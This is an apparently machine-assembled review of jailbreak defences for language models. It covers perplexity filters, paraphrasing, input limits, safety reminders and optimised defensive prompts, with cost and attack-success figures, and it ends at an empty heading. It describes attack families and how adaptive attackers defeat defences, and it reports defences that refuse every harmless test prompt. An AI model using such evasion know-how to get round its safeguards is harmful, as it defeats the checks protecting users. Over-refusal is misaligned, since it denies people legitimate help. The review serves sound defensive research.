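# Single-Query, Multi-Query and White-Box Defences Against Jailbreaks

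## What a jailbreak defence can see and what it costs

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. Chat models such as GPT, Claude and Llama refuse most plainly worded requests for working malware or a recipe for a poison. But their training doesn't cover every way of asking, so someone who rewords the request or adds certain unusual characters to it can sometimes still get an answer.

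Jailbreak defences are added around or inside a trained model, usually called the target model, to try to catch attacks that its training failed to prevent. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 63 defences and 116 attacks in work from 2022 to August 2026. Some defences only edit the prompt, while others read the model's internal calculations as it runs. They differ considerably in cost and in how often they interfere with ordinary questions.

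Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sort attacks that fit in a single message into roughly these classes:

- Optimised character strings: a search program keeps changing a string of characters until adding it to a harmful request makes a model comply.
- Role-play and disguise: the attacker wraps the request in a persona, a story, a coding exercise or some other format that hides what it asks for.
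- Automated rewriting: another language model rewrites the request again and again and keeps the versions that work.

An attacker can also spread a request over many turns of a conversation, and a defence that checks one message at a time may miss it. Much of the published testing, including Luo and Han's, covers only single messages.

### What the defender can see

When a model answers a prompt, software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then runs the tokens through its layers, which is called a forward pass. The numbers that the inner layers compute are called activations. The forward pass ends with a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

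A model's weights, often billions of numbers set during training, determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a number in the model or its input changed slightly.

Defences need different amounts of this:

- A black-box defence uses only the text going into the target model and the text coming out.
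- A grey-box defence also needs some numerical output, such as token probabilities, but not the weights.
- A white-box defence needs the target model's weights, gradients or activations.

People also use the terms single-query, multi-query and white-box for attackers, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A company that trains its own model holds the weights and can run a white-box defence, while the people attacking its chatbot see only text. A firm that rents the same model through an API, which carries text to the model and back, has to defend from outside and may see no more of the model than its attackers do. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to it and can run it without any filter the publisher put around it, so an outside defence protects only a hosted service.

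An attacker's access to one model can also help against another. Luo and Han tested closed models with attack strings that earlier researchers' methods had produced using access to open models. Within 15 tries per goal, the most successful of these attacks got harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4 on 44 of 100 goals and from GPT-4o on 9.

The main argument for black-box defences is that they can be used with any model. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) argue in *SMOOTHLLM* that an outside defender can only send queries to a closed model, so a widely usable defence must work with queries alone. White-box defences work with fewer models but can use more information about them. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort defences by whether they act before, during or after the target model's answer. Those that act during the answer look for gradients or activations that indicate a jailbreak,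 and typically need white-box access.

Whether a defence counts as black-box, grey-box or white-box depends more on its implementation than on the idea behind it. A perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a piece of text looks to a language model, can use a separate small model to score the incoming prompt. That version is black-box because it doesn't use the target model's probabilities or internal values. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that scores the target model's draft answers using that model's own probabilities. The paper lists it as white-box, though by the definitions above it needs only grey-box access.

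### Counting the calls for one prompt

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get candle wax out of a wool rug. With no defence, the target model gets one call, meaning one request for a complete answer. (A complete answer takes many forward passes, one for each new token or so, which is why calls are the handier unit.)

A single-query defence calls the target model only once per prompt. AlcaTRAz (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) inserts punctuation at certain places in the question and sends the altered question to the target. It does this with ordinary code, so no other model has to run.

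SmoothLLM, the method of Robey and colleagues, takes a vote over several copies of the question, each with some characters changed at random. The target model answers every copy, and a checker decides whether each answer amounts to a jailbreak. The user gets one of the answers that agree with the majority. With ten copies, the question about the rug requires ten target calls and ten checks. The checks may take very little compute, if they only look for stock phrases, or they may be ten calls to another model.

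The defender can also use a second model to check the question first. This may be a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, or a general language model instructed to identify the user's intent. Each question takes one call to the second model, followed by one to the target model only if the question passes.

| Defence | Calls to the target model | Calls to other models |
|---|---|---|
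| None | 1 | 0 |
| One rewrite by ordinary code | 1 | 0 |
| Vote over ten copies | 10 | 0 to 10, depending on the checker |
| Second model checks the prompt | 1, or 0 if the check blocks it | 1 |

A multi-query defence calls the target model, or a checker, several times for each prompt. Keeping the two columns apart matters because the models can differ greatly in size. The smallest guard model in Luo and Han's tests has 86 million parameters (weights), about a hundredth as many as a small chat model. Their most protective combination of defences has 43 billion parameters in total, and they timed it guarding a target model with only 8 billion.

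### Cost per prompt and cost of design

Run-time overhead is what a defence adds to the processing of every prompt, including calls to a model. Wang and colleagues measure two other parts of it, extra delay and extra memory. Extra delay is the average response time with the defence minus the average without it. Extra memory is the same difference in peak memory use on the graphics processors that run the models.

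The delay a defence adds isn't always proportional to the number of model calls it makes. A defender with enough hardware can run ten copies in parallel and wait only for the slowest, though the computing bill is still about ten times as high. A check on the prompt can run before the target model or alongside it, but a check on the finished answer has to wait for the answer. The delay also depends on the set-up. When Mia and colleagues timed SmoothLLM inside a tool-using assistant, it raised the average response time from 72 to 825 seconds with one small model (about elevenfold) and from 14 to 59 seconds with another (about fourfold).

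Design cost is what the defender pays once, before the first user arrives. For a guard model this is mostly training. For AlcaTRAz it is a search. Reš and colleagues kept a population of 50 candidate rewriting rules and tried each on 230 prompts, for 105 rounds:

$$50 \times 230 \times 105 = 1{,}207{,}500 \text{ target calls}$$

The search also needed as many calls to a judge model that scored the answers, bringing the total to about 2.4 million. A ten-copy vote needs no preparation, but it makes nine extra target calls on every prompt. If every call takes about the same compute and the vote's own checks are ignored, the vote has used more compute than the whole search after about 270,000 prompts, which a busy service could handle in a day. The search compares less favourably if the rule has to be relearned often, and Reš and colleagues expect that the rule may need periodic updating as attacks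 change.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure of protection is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted jailbreaks that a judge counts as having produced harmful help. For $n$ attempts with answers $R_1, \dots, R_n$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{JB}(R_j),$$

where $\mathrm{JB}(R_j)$ is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. Lower is better for the defender.

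It is less clear what should count as an attempt. Some researchers average over every try. Others give the attacker several tries at each harmful goal and count a success if any try works. Luo and Han list both measures, which can give very different results. If each try independently has a 10% chance of success, the average is 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. Even without a jailbreak, when Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model, it complied at least once on 58% of goals within 5 tries, 83% within 15 and 98% within 80. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same number of tries.

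ASR can also be low because the model doesn't understand the prompt. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B, a small open model, answered 55% of harmful requests when asked directly, but an average of 25% after attacks had rewritten them. In some cases the model couldn't make sense of the rewritten text. A defence that scrambles prompts could lower ASR in the same way, but it would also scramble the question about the rug.

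### The effect on harmless requests

The easiest way to reach an ASR of zero is to refuse everything, or as Robey and colleagues put it, "to never generate any output". Mia and colleagues tested two defences that let no harmful answers through on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Both also refused all 250 safe prompts. One of the two, a small classifier from Meta called Prompt Guard, used about 139 tokens per request where the undefended system used 2,286, mostly because it refused to answer.

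The figure probably depends more on that configuration than on Prompt Guard 2 itself. Luo and Han ran it in a different set-up and found that the quality of ordinary answers fell by less than 1%.

Studies therefore need to report benign performance alongside ASR. Benign performance is how well the defended model answers harmless requests compared with the undefended one. XSTest measures over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. AlpacaEval measures the quality of open-ended answers. A judge model compares them with a reference model's answers to the same ordinary instructions, and the score is the share of wins, corrected for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Many studies also use multiple-choice questions, which are quick to mark.

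These measures can give very different results because each detects a different kind of damage. When Hong and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on five open models, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points while the IFEval score fell by 13.9. A model can often choose the right letter when a question is slightly garbled, but writing a reply that meets every stated condition is harder because the garbling may have altered one of the conditions.

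Refusal rates don't capture every failure a defence causes. Hong and colleagues also tested back-translation, in which a model reconstructs the prompt from a first answer, on six hosted models. Refusals of open-ended harmless prompts rose by only 2.6 points, but the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about how to reply, dropped by 60. JailGuard, which compares the answers to altered copies of a prompt, raised refusals by 26.4 points and lowered the IFEval score by 12.4. A study that reported only one of these measures would therefore rank the two defences in the opposite order from a study that reported only the other.

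### The judge and the attacker

A person or a program has to decide which answers are harmful. Early studies often searched for stock refusal phrases, but this method misclassifies answers in which the model opens with a warning and then helps anyway. Most researchers now use a language model or a trained classifier as the judge. Luo and Han labelled 500 answers by hand, deliberately including many that were hard for automated judges, and compared the verdicts of four such judges with their own labels. Agreement ranged from 69% to 82% on answers from undefended models and from 75% to 90% on answers from defended ones.

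The text given to the judge can matter even more. Hong and colleagues had the same classifier mark a set of saved answers to one disguise attack twice. When they gave it the full disguised prompt as the description of the harmful behaviour, it marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on which model had helped to write the attack. When they gave it the original plain request instead, it marked 3% to 18% of the same answers as harmful. This gap is larger than most reported differences between defences, so ASRs from papers with different judges can't simply be ranked together.

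Results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt to the defence. In a fixed test, researchers replay prompts prepared without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. Reš and colleagues distinguish between attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who know that some defence is running, and those who know the exact rule. They test only the unaware attacker and claim no robustness against one who knows the rule. Hong and colleagues go a little further by letting automated attacks search against the whole defended system, though they don't redesign the attacks for each defence.

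In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

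## Perplexity filters and other limits on the input

The simplest single-query defences act on the prompt before the target model receives it. Some block prompts that look abnormal, and others clean up the text and pass it on.

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model predicts badly. The model gives each token in the prompt a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

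$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose the four tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Their negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 0.69, which average 1.04, so the perplexity is $e^{1.04}$, or about 2.8. If all four tokens have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000, the same as if the model guessed evenly among 1,000 possible tokens each time.

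Optimised character strings tend to score very high, because they rarely form words or sentences.

The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attackers typically calculate perplexity with the target model, while defenders more often use one separate model for all prompts, which keeps the filter black-box.

Scoring a prompt takes little computing because the whole prompt is already written, so one forward pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens, unless the prompt is too long for the scoring model. The filter in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, documented in *Jailbreak Protection*, uses a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Checks on prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens took an average of 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor and about two seconds on an ordinary processor.

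### Setting the threshold

The defender has to choose the perplexity above which the filter rejects a prompt. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to score 1,407 prompts with optimised strings, 79 jailbreaks written by people and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the prompts with optimised strings scored above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than these attacks, so no threshold separated the two groups cleanly.

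Many of those ordinary prompts were very short, while an attack with an optimised string is fairly long because the string is added to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. They measured it with an F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the share of attacks caught. The classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000 alone. In the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 attacks with optimised strings but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

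A long prompt can also hide a short string. If a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, followed by ten strange ones with a probability of 0.001 each, its overall perplexity is only about 16. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately and blocks the prompt if any stretch is over the threshold. With windows of ten tokens, the last window has a perplexity of 1,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions on five open models of six or seven billion parameters. Each target scored its own prompts, which makes their filter grey-box. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore passes all of those requests by design, so the target's own training has to make it refuse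 them.

The plain and windowed perplexity filters both caught at least 99% of the optimised strings. The plain filter also blocked an average of 6% of harmless AlpacaEval instructions, and the windowed filter blocked 9%. With Vicuna, the figures were 11% and 15%. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one harmless prompt in ten untenable, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead of discarding them.

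NVIDIA reports a far lower false-positive rate, 0.04%, for a filter that scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately. The difference probably comes largely from the threshold. Jain and colleagues set theirs just above the scores of ordinary sentences, while NVIDIA set its default, about 1,846, at the second-lowest score among 50 prompts with optimised strings. The filter therefore catches 49 of those 50 by construction, which doesn't show how well it would do on new strings. Attacks that are only slightly strange can also pass more easily under such a high threshold.

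A threshold can also come from real traffic. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compares questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with 128 optimised strings. A one-billion-parameter scorer separated the two almost perfectly. The strings were secret phrases for identifying copies of a model, not jailbreaks, but they came from a search program similar to those that produce jailbreaks.

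### Fluent attacks and odd but harmless prompts

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which has little to do with what it means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 scores of three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Adding one letter raises the score more than sevenfold without changing the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning, but the score stays fairly low.

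A jailbreak in the form of a story or a role-play is ordinary prose, so its perplexity is about as low as that of other prose. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreaks at five thresholds, and it flagged none of them. Automated rewriting can also produce fluent attacks. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports that a windowed filter, set to block 0.5% of harmless prompts, cut the success of several string-based attacks to nearly zero, although an attack that kept the request readable still often worked.

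NVIDIA's toolkit has a second check for long, fluent jailbreaks. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and blocks the prompt if the result is too high. This caught 31% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and wrongly blocked 7% of the other prompts. Many of the false alarms resembled system prompts, the instructions a developer writes for a model. Many legitimate users also send long, well-written instructions.

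Attackers who know about the filter can include perplexity in their search. When Jain and colleagues tried this, almost all their strings passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At other string lengths, up to 32% passed. When they made the search favour predictable text more strongly, the attack soon stopped working. Jain and colleagues took this as a sign that the search programs of 2023 were weak, and warned that better ones might appear.

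Among harmless prompts, Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores for code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English, unusual symbols and text in other languages. GPT-2 learned mostly from English web pages, so it predicts these less well. One-word messages such as "continue" and "yes" gave no valid score, though they make sense in a conversation. NVIDIA warns that both of its checks will produce significantly more false positives on code and non-English text.

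A perplexity filter wouldn't affect all programmers equally. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) compares the perplexity of code in different languages across 18 models. Shell, Perl, R, Ruby and C had the highest perplexity, while Java, Go, C# and PHP had the lowest. A single threshold would probably block someone asking about a shell script more often than someone asking about Java.

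### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Blocking a prompt because it contains a typo is harsh. Jain and colleagues also tested two ways of changing the prompt, hoping to break an optimised string while keeping the question intact.

In paraphrasing, another language model rewords the prompt before it reaches the target, which requires one extra model call. Retokenisation keeps the wording but splits the text into smaller tokens than usual, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". It needs no extra model, but the defender must control how the target splits text, which a text-only API doesn't allow.

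The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded in their tests. The retokenisation column is for the setting that worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco.

| Target model | Plain request | With optimised string | String, after paraphrasing | String, after retokenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested |
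| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | not tested | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the adversarial string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it couldn't make a model refuse requests it would have answered without the string. Alpaca complied with almost every plain harmful request, and its attack success rate fell only because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful prompt. A faithful paraphrase also keeps the meaning of a role-play prompt, so there is little reason to expect paraphrasing to stop a role-play jailbreak.

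Paraphrasing lowered the quality of ordinary answers, as measured by AlpacaEval, by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have come from ChatGPT answering a question instead of rewriting it. The test also capped paraphrases at 100 tokens, which would ruin many long prompts. An attacker with access to the paraphrasing model's weights also has a way round the defence. Jain and colleagues found an input that made one such model reproduce an optimised string exactly.

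Retokenisation protected less and still lowered win rates on AlpacaEval, from 54% to 48% for Vicuna and from 53% to 49% for Guanaco. Vicuna also answered 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%. Jain and colleagues suggest that refusal training works less well on text split into tokens in unfamiliar ways.

### Limits on length, characters, language and format

A developer can also set fixed rules for what users may type. These rules need little or no computing, and the developer can easily tell a user why a prompt broke one.

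A cap on input length makes it harder to fit in an elaborate persona or story, and Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* recommends one for this reason. A cap also limits the computation needed for defences such as erase-and-check, which runs more checks on longer inputs. But a tight cap rules out tasks such as summarising a report, reviewing a contract or finding a bug in a long file, and a short jailbreak still fits.

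Limits on characters counter changes that a person can't see but a computer processes differently. An attacker might insert invisible characters into a word, or replace a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) recommends converting variants of a character to one standard form, removing invisible characters and flagging words that mix alphabets. These steps can damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of some words, and some emoji use another to join their parts. One common conversion turns "x²" into "x2", which is a problem for a mathematics tutor. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks* therefore also recommends separate rules for each writing system.

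Such cleaning works better when its author foresaw the attack. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tests two cleaning programs against attacks on the model Laya. One program cut the success rate of attacks using unusual characters from 36% to 25%. The other, written with those attacks in mind, cut it to 2%.

A service may limit the languages it accepts because safety training is often weaker in some of them. *Attention-Aware GNN-based Input Defense against Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of training data, which makes harmful requests in less common languages more likely to succeed. Accepting only English and French blocks those requests, but it also turns away everyone who writes in another language and may block a harmless request to translate a letter from one.

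Format limits can stop requests hidden in a code or cipher. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects these requests by counting characters per token. A tokenizer has single tokens for common words but breaks unfamiliar text into small pieces. In one of the paper's examples, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in English and 294 after a simple letter-shifting cipher, so characters per token fell from 4.8 to 2.1.

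Zychlinski and Kainan tested this check on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. With thresholds between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, accuracy was at least 99% for every encoding, while perplexity alone didn't clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones. The check requires only the software that splits text into tokens, not a model. It worked much less well for Chinese and Arabic, which also take many tokens, so they add a test that recognises such scripts first. They didn't test encoded text in those scripts. A programmer who pastes in encoded data to find out what it contains would probably also trigger the filter.

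The strictest format limit is to remove free text. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends letting users choose from a validated list where possible, such as a list of films. A user who can only pick a film can't write a jailbreak, but also can't ask anything the developer didn't expect.

A narrow application can often accept strict limits on its input. A cinema's booking assistant loses little if it accepts only messages of up to 200 characters, in two languages, with no computer code. People expect a general assistant to translate, debug programs and read long documents, so the same limits would block much of its ordinary work.

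GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, is an example of a narrow application. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a record from the department responsible for it, the chatbot draws its answers only from government web pages. It also rejects any question containing text that matches the pattern of a phone number, email address or payment card number. That rule is meant to protect personal data rather than to stop jailbreaks, and it would be a nuisance in a general assistant, where people often paste in emails to get help with a reply.

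The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that people asked the chatbot about 26,000 questions in two public pilots and made 508 jailbreak attempts, none of which succeeded. This result can't be credited to the fixed limits alone, because the chatbot also makes extra calls to a language model to check questions and answers, as *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains. The chatbot is designed not to answer questions beyond government guidance, and it answered 88% of those within its scope.

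## Safety instructions added to the prompt

A developer can also add fixed text, such as an instruction to refuse harmful requests, without changing the user's own wording. The target model processes the two together and answers once, so this is a single-query defence that needs no second model. The added text can go before the user's prompt, after it or both.

Some developers write the safety instructions themselves, while others let a search program choose them. Researchers published the best-known examples of both approaches in 2023 and 2024 and tested them on models that companies have since replaced, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

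### Text written by hand

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) puts one reminder before the user's prompt and another after it. Both tell ChatGPT that it "should not generate harmful or misleading content". The idea comes from psychology, where people use reminders to keep to a behaviour. Xie and colleagues expected reminders around the whole prompt to set an outer context that a jailbreak's persona couldn't easily override.

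They combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful requests, which gave 580 attacks.

| Model | ASR without reminders | ASR with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 87% | 70% |

The reminders helped Vicuna least. Its developers had put little emphasis on safety in training, and Xie and colleagues concluded that a reminder only works if the model has already learned what to refuse.

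Using both reminders protected ChatGPT better than using either alone, and the reminder before the prompt helped more than the one after it. Using both also worked fairly well when the attacker told the model to ignore the surrounding instructions. It worked much less well against a multi-step attack that tried to extract people's email addresses and included a fake reply showing that the model had already agreed to cooperate. For one set of addresses, the reminders only reduced that attack's success rate from 93% to 80%.

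A developer can also add example refusals to the prompt. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes putting one or two invented exchanges before the user's prompt, each with a harmful request and a refusal. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so these examples can make the model more likely to refuse a harmful request. The examples don't have to be about the same subject as the user's request.

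To explain why so few examples might be enough, Wei and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of harmful behaviour, with weight $\lambda$, and safe behaviour, with weight $1-\lambda$. Suppose a refusal is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable under safe behaviour. Under their assumptions, the odds of harmful to safe behaviour after $k$ refusals are then at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{-k\Delta}.$$

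If the harmful weight starts at 20% and a refusal is ten times as probable under safe behaviour, one example of a refusal lowers the weight to about 2.4% and two lower it to about 0.25%. But the calculation also assumes that the wording of a request doesn't affect which behaviour follows, and jailbreaks work through their wording. It is therefore more useful for explaining why examples help than for estimating how much.

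In tests by Wei and colleagues, adding refusal examples to the prompt cut the success rate of optimised attack strings against Llama-2 from 21% to 0%. They report that the examples add no more than 2% to the computation.

Goal prioritisation combines instructions and examples. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that jailbreaks succeed because training gives a model two goals, helpfulness and safety, without making clear which matters more. A self-reminder stresses safety but doesn't rank it above helpfulness. The paper's prompt states that safety comes first, then gives two examples, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful question with a refusal. It also instructs the model to write a short analysis of each request before answering, and the developer can hide this analysis from the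 user.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on all 1,000 combinations of 50 jailbreak prompts and 20 harmful questions. The attack success rate fell from 66% to 4% on ChatGPT, compared with 28% for self-reminders, and from 48% to 3% on GPT-4. When they left out either the examples or the analysis, ChatGPT's rate rose to about 11%. Changing the examples or rewording the instruction made little difference on ChatGPT, where the rate averaged 4.5% across seven versions.

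Smaller models benefited less. ASR fell from 58% to 35% on Vicuna-7B and from 68% to 19% on Vicuna-33B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more capable models being better at following both complicated jailbreaks and defensive instructions.

All three of these defences are black-box from start to finish.

### Text chosen by a search

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), which Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) introduced in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, searches for a string of 20 tokens to place after the user's prompt. It works much like a search for an attack string, except that it looks for tokens that make a refusal more likely. If $s$ is the defensive string and $x^{*}(s)$ is the jailbreak that makes a harmful answer most probable while $s$ is in place, the search tries to solve

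$$\min_{s}\; -\ln p\big(\text{refusal} \mid x^{*}(s),\, s\big).$$

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2-7B for 500 steps, using 25 harmful requests:

1. At regular intervals, the program applies three kinds of jailbreak to each request: an optimised string, an automated rewrite and a hand-written prompt. It keeps the one that makes a harmful answer most probable despite the current defensive string.
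2. It uses gradients to find replacement tokens that should make a refusal more probable.
3. It tests a sample of these replacements and keeps the best.

RPO's search takes a few hours and needs white-box access. It produces a fixed piece of text that the developer can add to any model's prompts, so RPO is black-box at run time.

Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) also places its text after the user's prompt, but it searches for readable sentences. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, start from a hand-written sentence and have GPT-4 rewrite it several times. The program then repeatedly scores the candidates, keeps the best ones, swaps in synonyms, exchanges parts between candidates and has GPT-4 revise some of them. The score for a candidate $d$ rewards refusals of jailbreaks and normal answers to harmless requests:

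$$S(d) = \alpha \ln p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{jailbreak}, d) + \beta \ln p(\text{normal answer} \mid \text{harmless request}, d)$$

The search needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients, so DPP is grey-box at design time and black-box at run time. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between protection and helpfulness. Xiong and colleagues gave helpfulness ten times the weight of refusal for Llama-2-7B and did the reverse for Mistral-7B, which had weaker safety training.

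They compared DPP with the earlier methods on six kinds of attack. The win rates are for harmless AlpacaEval instructions.

| Defence | Llama-2 ASR | Llama-2 adaptive ASR | Llama-2 win rate | Mistral ASR | Mistral adaptive ASR | Mistral win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – | 81% | 99% | – | 90% |
| Self-reminder | 6% | 24% | 65% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| Goal prioritisation | 10% | 35% | 34% | 22% | 63% | 57% |
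| RPO | 17% | 53% | 79% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DPP | 4% | 16% | 83% | 2% | 47% | 75% |

In the adaptive tests, the attacker could query the model with the defence in place. These tests used a somewhat different set of attacks, so the two ASR columns for a model aren't exactly comparable. Even so, DPP's ASR on Mistral rose from 2% to 47% once the attacker could adapt to the defence.

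DPP's 83% win rate on Llama-2 comes from the best of three searches from different starting sentences. The other two gave 75% and 71%. Xiong and colleagues judged most answers by checking for stock refusal phrases, including "I'm sorry". The text selected for Mistral tells the model to begin with those words if the question "relates to defective components". An answer that apologised and then helped would count as a refusal, so the true ASR may be higher.

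The text chosen for Llama-2, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question," doesn't mention safety at all. Both sentences are readable, unlike RPO's string, but their meaning doesn't explain why they work.

The best position for the safety text may depend on the attack. DPP worked better after the user's prompt than before it, especially against optimised strings that the attacker had tuned to the defence. These succeeded 15% of the time when DPP came after the prompt and 57% when it came before. Xie and colleagues found that a single reminder worked better before the prompt, but they tested hand-written persona attacks on ChatGPT.

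### Using the text on another model

RPO's usefulness depends largely on transfer, meaning that text tuned on one model also works on others. A customer who wants to use RPO with a closed model has to tune the text on an open model and hope it transfers.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the string can work on other models because it strengthens a tendency to refuse that most chat models already have. They tested the string from Llama-2-7B on other models using JailbreakBench and HarmBench.

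| Model | Automated rewriting, JailbreakBench | Average of six attacks, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (used for the search) | 4% → 0% | 9.7% → 3.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 48.0% → 29.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 27.2% → 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

The string clearly had some effect on models that weren't used in the search. It did little to protect Vicuna against hand-written jailbreaks, whose success rate fell only from 79% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to Vicuna's lack of safety training, much as Xie and colleagues did with self-reminders.

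The gains on HarmBench were also much smaller, only partly because four of its six attacks weren't used in the search. Even against automated rewriting, which was used in the search, the string only lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 34% to 31%. HarmBench also covers kinds of request that the search didn't include, such as copyright infringement.

Zhou and colleagues report that optimised strings tuned against RPO never succeeded on Llama-2. But their version of the attack succeeded only 2% of the time on Llama-2 without a defence. Xiong and colleagues used a version that succeeded 55% of the time on the undefended model and 92% of the time when they tuned it against RPO.

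A study from May 2026 looks at how to choose the model from which to borrow a defence. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers. They sent the same prompts to every model and used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to represent the answers. If $\mu_{iq}$ is the average list of numbers for model $i$'s answers to prompt $q$, the distance between models $i$ and $j$ over $m$ prompts is

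$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} \lVert \mu_{iq} - \mu_{jq} \rVert^2}.$$

Two models are close if they tend to give similar answers, regardless of who made them. The method needs only text from each model. The "behavioral geometry" in the title is the map produced by the distances between models.

The defence was a single refusal example placed before the user's prompt. Helm and colleagues collected 220 candidate examples and tried all of them on 23 models, with 99 attacks each, to find the best example for each model. That took

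$$23 \times 220 \times 99 = 500{,}940 \text{ target calls.}$$

They then used these examples on other models. Two judges marked the answers. One looked for refusal phrases, and the other was a language model. The table gives the average drop in ASR across the 30 models that came from the same provider as a model they had tuned an example on.

| Source of the example | Drop by keyword judge | Drop by model judge |
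|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |
| The model with the most similar answers | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |

Choosing by similarity was better under both judges, though by less than one point under the model judge. The larger benefit may be that the design stage needs fewer calls. On 15 models, examples tuned on three well-chosen models gave 93% or 99% of the protection from tuning on all 23, depending on the judge. The search with three models needs about 65,000 calls, roughly an eighth as many as with all 23.

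A developer might not need to match models. On the same 15 models, using the single best example for every model worked as well as the matching rule or slightly better. Helm and colleagues identified that example only by comparing results afterwards, so a developer wouldn't have known in advance which one to use. They conclude that the quality of the candidate examples limits protection more than the choice of model does.

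### Extra tokens and harmless requests

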